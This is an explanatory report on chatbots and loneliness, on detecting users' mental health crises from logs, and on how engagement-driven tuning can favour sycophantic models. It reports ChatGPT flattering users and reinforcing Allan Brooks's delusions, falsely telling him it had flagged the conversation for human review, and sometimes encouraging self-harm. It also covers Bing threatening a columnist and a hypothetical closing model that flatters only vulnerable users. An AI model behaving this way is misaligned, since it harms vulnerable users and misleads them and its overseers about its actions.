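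Repeated surveys can show which change came first. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated after that. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop, but the surveys measured isolation with a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

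The link from loneliness to chatbot use therefore appears with both measures, and the link from use to loneliness with only one. Even the evidence for the first link is incomplete, because breakups were followed by lower social connection four months later but not by more chatbot use. If loneliness drives people to chatbots, use should rise after a breakup, though it may have risen for a few weeks and fallen again before the next survey. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

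Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and linked sustained use to lower well-being. Their study also can't establish whether use causes the harm or vulnerable people use more, because its participants, too, chose how much to use the product.

### Why the results differ

| Study | People and duration | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 adults analysed, 15 minutes | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | Loneliness fell about as much as with a person |
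| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 adults, 15 minutes a day | Answering questions only | Relief after each conversation, no faster decline over the week |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | Fellow student or one-sentence journal | Better mood than journaling, but no benefit for loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults, three weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
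| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Colder versions of the same model | More attachment, no measurable effect on health |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, one year | None, because people chose their own use | More isolation after more use on one measure of two |

The timing of the questions explains much of the disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the students in Li and Dunn's trial answered the loneliness questionnaire on day 15. If the relief mostly wears off overnight, it would appear in the first measurement but barely in the second. Kirk and colleagues found that the same people were in a better mood after each conversation but showed no improvement after a month.

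How well a chatbot does also depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot did much better than sitting alone without a phone, about as well as 15 minutes with a stranger on a paid survey site, and worse than two weeks with someone at the same university. The comparison with a fellow student is the relevant one for a user who has a willing friend, while the comparison with sitting alone may be the relevant one for a user who would otherwise have no company.

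Small trials could also have missed a small benefit. In the week-long experiment, the gap between people who had just chatted and the control group was only about 0.14 standard deviations on some days. A comparison of two groups of 78, as in the Replika trial, would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A finding of no significant difference in a trial of that size therefore doesn't rule out an effect that would matter across millions of users.

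Findings differ on which users benefit. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaced human contact and increased loneliness, particularly among people who already lacked support. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites a study of structured mental health programmes in which lonelier and less supported people gained the most. These findings are compatible because a programme with a set purpose is different from open-ended conversation every night.

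Experience with companions may also change how people respond to chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to perceive it much as they perceived their own companions. A trial that recruits mostly newcomers could therefore underestimate how readily established users become attached.

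For the average adult who talks to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, these results suggest that *b* is close to zero, with brief relief after a conversation and no clear lasting effect in either direction. They don't justify limiting everyone's use. They also don't show what to do about Dana, because no trial assigned anyone to use a chatbot for three hours a night. The closest experiment is the two-week break from AI assistants that Dolan described, after which regular users felt less lonely. This suggests that use is harmful, although people's expectations could explain the result, as in the experiments on quitting Facebook.

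### People the trials leave out

The trials recruited adults from online survey panels and first-year university students, and none included children. Only about 80 participants (4%) in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support, so even a large effect on them would barely change the average. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which was a sensible precaution but ruled out much of what a distressed person would use it for.

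People in acute danger are largely missing from these studies because researchers can't ethically assign a suicidal person to an untested chatbot, and someone in a psychotic or manic episode is unlikely to complete a month of surveys. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, but they used it only to report technical faults. The researchers warn that their results describe the general population, and that recent reports of mental health crises suggest vulnerable users can come to serious harm.

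Some people in danger say that a chatbot helped them. A 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues found that students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student but felt well supported by it, and Kirk and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that chatbots may reduce suicidal thoughts. Such reports deserve weight, because if a companion kept even a few people alive, that would matter more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation in average well-being. But a survey reaches only people who survived and kept using the app, so it may miss those whom the chatbot made worse. It also can't show what the respondents would have done without the app.

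Even a trial that included these people would need to be very large to detect a rare harm. If none of the 1,820 people who finished Kirk and colleagues' main trial had a crisis because of the AI, the true risk could still be as high as 3/1,820, or about one in 600, by a standard statistical rule. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be two million people.

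## Whether usage data can reveal a mental health crisis

A company's logs cover every user, so it can look for rare crises without recruiting participants. It can examine usage patterns, such as hours of use, time of day and sudden increases, or the content of conversations, which is more intrusive to examine but can be far more explicit.

### Usage patterns

No public study appears to test usage patterns against clinical outcomes, such as hospital admissions or suicide attempts, in chatbot users. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it used a symptom questionnaire instead. In it, 766 adults donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 depression form without its question about suicidal thoughts, so the results concern depression and not suicide risk. Of these adults, 195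 scored ten or more, the threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

People with symptoms had about as many conversations in their histories as the others, with medians of 101 and 106. A larger share of their conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2%, compared with 9.7% for the others), and the gap was the same in the 90 days before the questionnaire. Sehgal and colleagues can't say why, but they mention insomnia, loneliness, shift work and caring for others as possible reasons.

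The night-time gap is 0.36 standard deviations, slightly larger than the gap in total time that Facebook found between people with and without problematic use. It is still small for identifying individuals. If the night-time share of use followed a bell curve in both groups, a company that flagged everyone with a higher night-time share than 95% of people without symptoms would catch only about 10% of those with symptoms.

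Sudden changes in usage might be more telling, because a crisis is a change from a person's usual state. People entering a manic episode often need much less sleep, so several days of messages at all hours from someone who used to log off at eleven could be a strong sign, though a student with a thesis due could show the same pattern. A check for sudden changes would never flag Dana's three hours at the same time every night, however bad things were.

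Researchers could test whether usage data reveals a mental health crisis by linking consenting users' logs to their medical records. They would compare how often use changed before a hospital admission with how often it changed in the same way among people who stayed well. If one participant in 1,000 had a crisis during the study, they would need about 100,000 participants to observe 100 crises.

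Accounts from people who have already come to harm can't show whether usage data can reveal a mental health crisis. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected from affected users and from their relatives and friends. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 of them. Intensive use was described in 22.7% of the reports and lost sleep in 15.7%, but the form for relatives and friends asked about neither, so the true shares could be much higher. The reports also leave out people who used a chatbot intensively without coming to harm. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 reports that gave one, which suggests many of these people had a long usage history before anyone reported a problem.

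### What people write

Sehgal and colleagues found slightly larger differences in the content of conversations. Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness made up 2.0% of the total for people with symptoms and 0.7% for the others, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. The researchers then trained a model to predict from language alone who had symptoms. Given one person from each group, it would rank the person with symptoms higher 59% of the time. By a rough calculation, night-time use alone would do about as well. At its standard setting, the trained model caught 49% of people with symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. Sehgal and colleagues consider this too weak for screening.

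Software finds explicit statements about suicide much more easily than it finds depression. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The model marked 81 user messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers checked all of them and agreed with 69 (85%). They agreed with 82 of the 133 messages it marked as expressing violent thoughts (62%).

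Twelve false alarms about suicide is very few for logs of that size. But the researchers checked only the messages that the software had marked, so the number it missed is unknown. People often use euphemisms, which it may have missed. All 19 people had also shown signs of delusions. A service with ordinary users has to handle messages from crime novelists, nurses and people quoting song lyrics, and Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to help the software distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

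Evidence about detecting attachment is more limited. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether a language model could spot signs of a one-sided bond with a chatbot. The model sometimes spotted them from the user's first message. However, the test used 30 dialogues, all written by an AI, and that is far too few to measure a low rate of false alarms.

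### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on how many chatbot users may be in crisis. The last column converts these figures into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
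| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added to get a total. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

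To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs in each category and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI didn't give the sample size or the error rate of its detection system, but it said it has to accept some false positives (users wrongly flagged as at risk) to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

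Because these conditions are so rare, even a tiny error rate can greatly distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users who were not at risk, those errors would make up a third of a 0.15% estimate. The system probably also misses some people, because those who are suicidal or psychotic may never mention it to a chatbot. The figures are based on signs in text during one week, and OpenAI didn't check them against diagnoses.

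Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. But being prone to delusions isn't an emergency, so this range doesn't contradict the 0.07%. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them.

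OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new prevalence figures, and the October 2025 estimates still seem to be the latest. At those rates, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. But ChatGPT's models and OpenAI's methods have changed since October.

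### Why a good test can be wrong most of the time

How far a company can trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is how common a condition is among all users before anyone looks at a signal. It also depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone). The share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

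If 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) are at risk, a hypothetical test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 1,200 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 998,500 users, or 49,925 people, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. If 20% of users were at risk, 80% of the same test's flags would be correct.

| Base rate | Specificity | People at risk | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
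|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 95% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,500 | 1,200 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| 20% | 95% | 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

The middle row shows that detecting something rare requires very high specificity. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% cuts false alarms by a factor of 50, and most flags are then correct. Software that looks for explicit statements of suicidal intent might reach that level. Usage patterns are far less accurate. Even at 95% specificity, night-time use would identify only about one in ten depressed people.

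Repeated flags can also help identify users at risk. If each flag were independent evidence, a second one from the hypothetical test would raise the chance that a user is at risk from 2% to 28%, and a third would raise it to 86%. In practice, the test tends to repeat the same mistake, so later flags add less evidence than this. For example, if a novelist is writing about a suicidal character, every chapter will trigger a flag.

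At ChatGPT's current size, the test in the first row would flag 61 million people a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content it must review. In 2026, OpenAI began letting adult users name a contact whom it may alert if the user seems to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff review every case before an alert goes out. Human review adds specificity only if the software first reduces the number of flags to what people can review.

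Dependence is easier to detect than a crisis if it is defined broadly. About a quarter of the young adults surveyed in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* called themselves dependent on AI. At that rate, most of the people flagged by a moderately good test would be dependent. Dependence also forms slowly, so a company can wait for more evidence. But OpenAI estimates that severe attachment is as rare as suicidal planning, so a test for it would have the same problem with false positives. A weak signal would be unreliable even for a common condition. If 20% of users were dependent, about two in three of those flagged by a signal no better than night-time use would not be.

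Usage data alone would miss most people in a mental health crisis and flag a great many who are safe. The content of people's messages is a better guide, at least for those who write about their crisis.

### The flags in the Adam Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, and they allege in unusual detail what the company's systems detected.

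Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the complaint, which alleges that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with confidence above 50% for 181 of them and above 90% for 23. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

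A confidence score of this kind estimates whether a message is about self-harm, not whether its writer is in danger. But even if OpenAI had ignored every flag below 90%, it would still have had 23 flagged messages from one teenager, and the weekly number of flags was rising. If the allegations are accurate, rarity doesn't explain why nobody stepped in. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress, so the software may have been scoring messages that no employee was assigned to read.

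Raine's usage also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred, according to TIME. A company could have detected an increase that large without reading his chats. It's hard to know how reliable a warning it would have been, because nobody has published how many healthy users show a similar increase, and this case is known only because of how it ended.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Whatever these claims imply about the cause, they support the view that the danger was detectable, because a chatbot that repeatedly urges someone to get help is picking up signs of risk in what that person writes.

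OpenAI has since added alerts for parents. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes an October 2026 report that found these alerts had failed.

### What classifiers found in Allan Brooks's conversation

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. Their exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). Accounts of its length range from three weeks to nearly a month, or 10 to 14 hours a day. Of all the cases here, this is the one where the hours alone should have stood out.

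Brooks's messages might not have triggered a distress alert, because for much of that time he believed he was making a great discovery. ChatGPT's replies were clearer evidence. With Brooks's permission, Adler ran the whole transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had built for its joint research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect this, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations.

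These percentages are alarming, but they would be more informative next to the same figures for ordinary users. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies were about equally sycophantic to people with and without symptoms of depression (3.86 and 3.83 on a five-point scale). If flattery was that widespread, a flattery classifier might not have distinguished Brooks from millions of other users. It would still have shown that the chatbot was misbehaving, and OpenAI could have corrected that without identifying who was unwell. Wrongly flagging a chatbot's reply also does far less harm than wrongly flagging a person as mentally ill.

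Brooks eventually broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the severe psychological effect on him. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that the staff's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The company thus missed even the most direct signal available, a user saying that the product had harmed him.

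In reply to Nolan, OpenAI pointed out that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It also listed improvements it had made since then, including reminders to take breaks.

### Why safeguards weakened in long conversations

After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall a similar problem in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and declared its love for a columnist during long conversations.

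Long conversations contain more failures partly because the chatbot has more chances to fail. If it handles 99% of risky messages well, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, even if its safeguards never weaken.

A chatbot's safeguards can weaken during long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in which it has agreed with someone, it is likely to keep agreeing. All that earlier text can reduce the influence of its safety training, which may not carry over well if it used mostly short exchanges. This explanation is likely, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to confirm it.

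Checks on single messages can miss warning signs because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains, a message may seem harmless on its own when the pattern within or across conversations is worrying. Questions about sleeping pills, a will and who would look after a dog might each look routine but be worrying together. The pattern can also stretch over many short chats. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than about 14 messages, although some users exchanged tens of thousands in total. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April 2025, the same month as an update that made it overly flattering. Because of that memory, opening a new chat may not give the user a fresh start.

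Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The researchers can't tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who are already absorbed are more likely to send or elicit them. Either way, the conversations with the weakest safeguards also add the most to engagement.

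On OpenAI's automated tests, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 92% of difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania or delusions, up from 27% for the August version. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. In a separate set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI put reliability above 95%, but it didn't define reliability, so the figure could refer to single replies or whole conversations.

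Some of the improvement may come from how OpenAI chose its tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models weren't handling well. Almost any change to a model would raise its score on cases its predecessor handled badly. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller but still substantial gain, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies.

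Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside researchers agreed GPT-5 was safer, but that a team of Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI has since worked on this. In February 2026 it described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

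Recognising distress is only useful if the chatbot then acts on it. In Moore and colleagues' logs, most of which came from GPT-4o, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56% of suicidal messages, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports more recent research, which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

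## How tuning a product for return visits can favour what harms vulnerable users

Companies choose which version of a chatbot to release largely by how users respond to it, and that choice affects how the chatbot answers someone in distress. The heaviest users can have the most influence on the choice, and some of them may be the people the chatbot harms.

### From candidate version to release and back

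Engineers train several candidate versions of a model, which may differ only in small ways, such as how often a reply ends with a question. They discard candidates that do badly on tests of ability and safety, and try the rest on random groups of users in an A/B test. The company picks the version that does best on its chosen measure, such as sessions per day or the share of users who return daily, and releases it to everyone. Users rate some replies, regenerate others, and continue or abandon conversations. Engineers use records of this behaviour to train the next candidates, and repeat the process.

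Users' reactions are used twice, first as training data and then to choose the winning version. This loop can cause unintended harm if a small group of users has a large effect on the total.

Suppose a chatbot has 950 ordinary users, who average one session a day, and 50 vulnerable users, who average eight. A new version flatters people more and is slower to let a conversation end. The vulnerable users open 25% more sessions, while the ordinary users find it tiresome and open 5% fewer.

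| Group | Daily sessions, old version | Daily sessions, new version | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 950 ordinary users | 950 | 902.5 | −5% |
| 50 vulnerable users | 400 | 500 | +25% |
| Everyone | 1,350 | 1,402.5 | +3.9% |

The company sees a 3.9% rise in sessions and releases the new version, although 95% of people use it less. Vulnerable users are only 5% of users, but they opened 30% of sessions under the old version. Their extra sessions would have offset a drop of up to 10.5% among ordinary users.

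A survey of average well-being might not reveal the problem either, because even a large change in 5% of people barely moves an average.

The release also changes who supplies the next round of data. Vulnerable users now open 36% of sessions, and if people give feedback in proportion to their use, they also supply 36% of the feedback. If two more updates had the same effects, the 50 vulnerable users would each open almost 16 sessions a day, and together they would account for 49% of all sessions. The company would have recorded 18% more sessions than at the start, while ordinary users' sessions had fallen by 14%. Real updates wouldn't repeat their effects so exactly, and some ordinary users would probably leave.

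Daily return rate reduces this distortion because it counts each person once. Suppose 570 of 950 ordinary users (60%) and 45 of 50 vulnerable users (90%) come back on a given day. If a new version lowers the ordinary users' rate to 57% and raises the vulnerable users' rate to 98%, about 28 fewer ordinary users and four more vulnerable users return, so the company would reject it. The vulnerable users have little effect on the total because most of them already came back every day.

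But the distortion can remain, because ordinary users who dislike the new tone may open fewer sessions and still come back daily if they need the chatbot for work. If their return rate slips only from 60% to 59.7%, the company loses about three people and gains four, so the flattering version has the higher return rate overall. A difference of one person in 1,000 would be too small to detect in a group this size, but a test on millions of users could detect it.

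### Chai's training on conversation length

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually open account of tuning a chatbot in this way for the companion app Chai. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, on past conversations to predict whether the user would keep talking. The chatbot then drafted four replies at each turn, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one.

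The team also trained a reward model to predict whether the user would accept a reply without regenerating it, and a third to predict both outcomes. In a 30-day A/B test, they compared versions of the chatbot using each of the three models with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---:|---:|
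| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people disliked raised retention twice as much as prolonging conversations did, though it barely lengthened them. A company can therefore raise retention by improving its product, so a rise in retention is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The paper's summary links the 30% gain in retention to conversations up to 70% longer, but conversations were only 17% longer in the test that measured retention.

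On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations in Chai's logs had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 1.2% must therefore have contained at least twice as many messages as the shorter half put together. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, so people who wanted to send more had a reason to subscribe.

The very long conversations made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 100 messages when they calculated it. This also kept the longest conversations from deciding the A/B tests. They describe no such limit for the training data, in which each chatbot reply was a separate example. Without one, a 500-message conversation would have supplied about 50 times as many examples as a ten-message one.

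### Why people can use a product more and value it less

Irvine and colleagues took longer conversations as a sign that people were enjoying themselves, and did not measure how they felt afterwards. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this assumption can fail even if a company cares only about its users' happiness. The paper compares the company to a party host. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may hope that someone will take the bowl away, but a host who judges by how much the guest has eaten will refill it.

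The model describes someone looking through a feed of posts or videos. This person has a considered self, which decides whether to open the app and whose satisfaction counts, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
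- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. This leads to two formulas:

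expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected satisfaction = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If expected satisfaction is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app. The results below are for *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Satisfaction per visit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
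| 0.9 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

As the company makes its content harder to stop using, sessions double in length while the user's satisfaction falls to zero. Engagement peaks at that point, where the user would be equally happy never opening the app. If the content becomes any harder to stop using, the user suddenly quits, which would baffle a company that had seen only rising engagement.

The company could also have reached ten items per visit by making its content interesting for longer. With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at zero, sessions average ten items and satisfaction is 10. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from that number which kind of product it has built.

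Greater moreishness isn't always bad in this model. A more gripping story may be both harder to put down and more worth reading, so engagement and satisfaction rise together up to a point. In a chatbot, an "item" would be a reply, and one way to raise *p* is to answer a user's goodbye with a hint at something they will miss.

The model is probably too optimistic about vulnerable users. It leaves out habit, and it assumes that people correctly foresee how a visit will go and stay away if it won't be worthwhile, which someone who is manic or emotionally dependent may be unable to do.

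### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, began tracking its usage closely in early 2023, some of his colleagues at OpenAI couldn't see why it mattered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

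Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

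OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a vaguer warning. In this account, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI put the A/B results ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its guidelines told models not to be sycophantic, but it had no test for sycophancy before release. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

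The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious examples, including one in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

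#### How thumbs-up data contributed

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy.

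*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) explains that when users' ratings reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat supporting someone and endorsing their beliefs as the same thing. A frightened user who writes that the neighbours are spying on them may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees and a thumbs-down to one that gently suggests another explanation. The second reply may be better for them, but the training data would record it as a failure.

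OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI hasn't published how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell whether giving the ratings less weight would have been enough.

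Ratings helped to shape HH during training, while daily return visits helped it win the A/B test. OpenAI has not said which users accounted for the higher return rate. Vulnerable users may have decided the result, as in the example of the 50 heavy users, or most people may have enjoyed the flattery for a few days. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

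The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Restoring an older version would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

### "Code Orange" and the case for return visits

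In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", which, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*, is the middle of OpenAI's three levels of urgency. He told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

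OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement", and it again defended return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model offers some support for this, because the considered self decides whether to open the app, which makes a return visit better evidence of value than a long session. A target for daily users is also hard to meet by increasing use among people who already come every day. In the example of 1,000 users, 615 came back on a given day under the old version, and a 5% increase would require 31 more. At most five of those could come from the 50 vulnerable users, and the rest would have to be ordinary or new users.

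However, people can also open an app on impulse, especially late at night. In experiments, Kirk and colleagues found that some people came to want an AI more while liking it less. A growth target also gives staff a reason to choose the warmer of two candidates when the safety evidence is unclear, though no published account shows that they did so after the Code Orange.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. He also wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a leaderboard on which users choose the better of two answers. Tangermann infers that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That worry is reasonable, but engineers can also use such signals to find wrong or unhelpful answers. ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025,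 and subscriber losses remained a problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI has also displeased some of its most attached users by retiring GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it every day. Fortune (2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, some of whom protested that the newer model discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed. If all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost only 0.1% of its daily users.

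### Models that treat susceptible users differently

In the example, ordinary users also got the flattering version, and they used it less. A model that adapts to each person could avoid that loss. If it flattered only the 50 vulnerable users, with the same effect on them, total sessions would rise by 7.4%, the return rate would rise slightly, and ordinary users would have no reason to complain.

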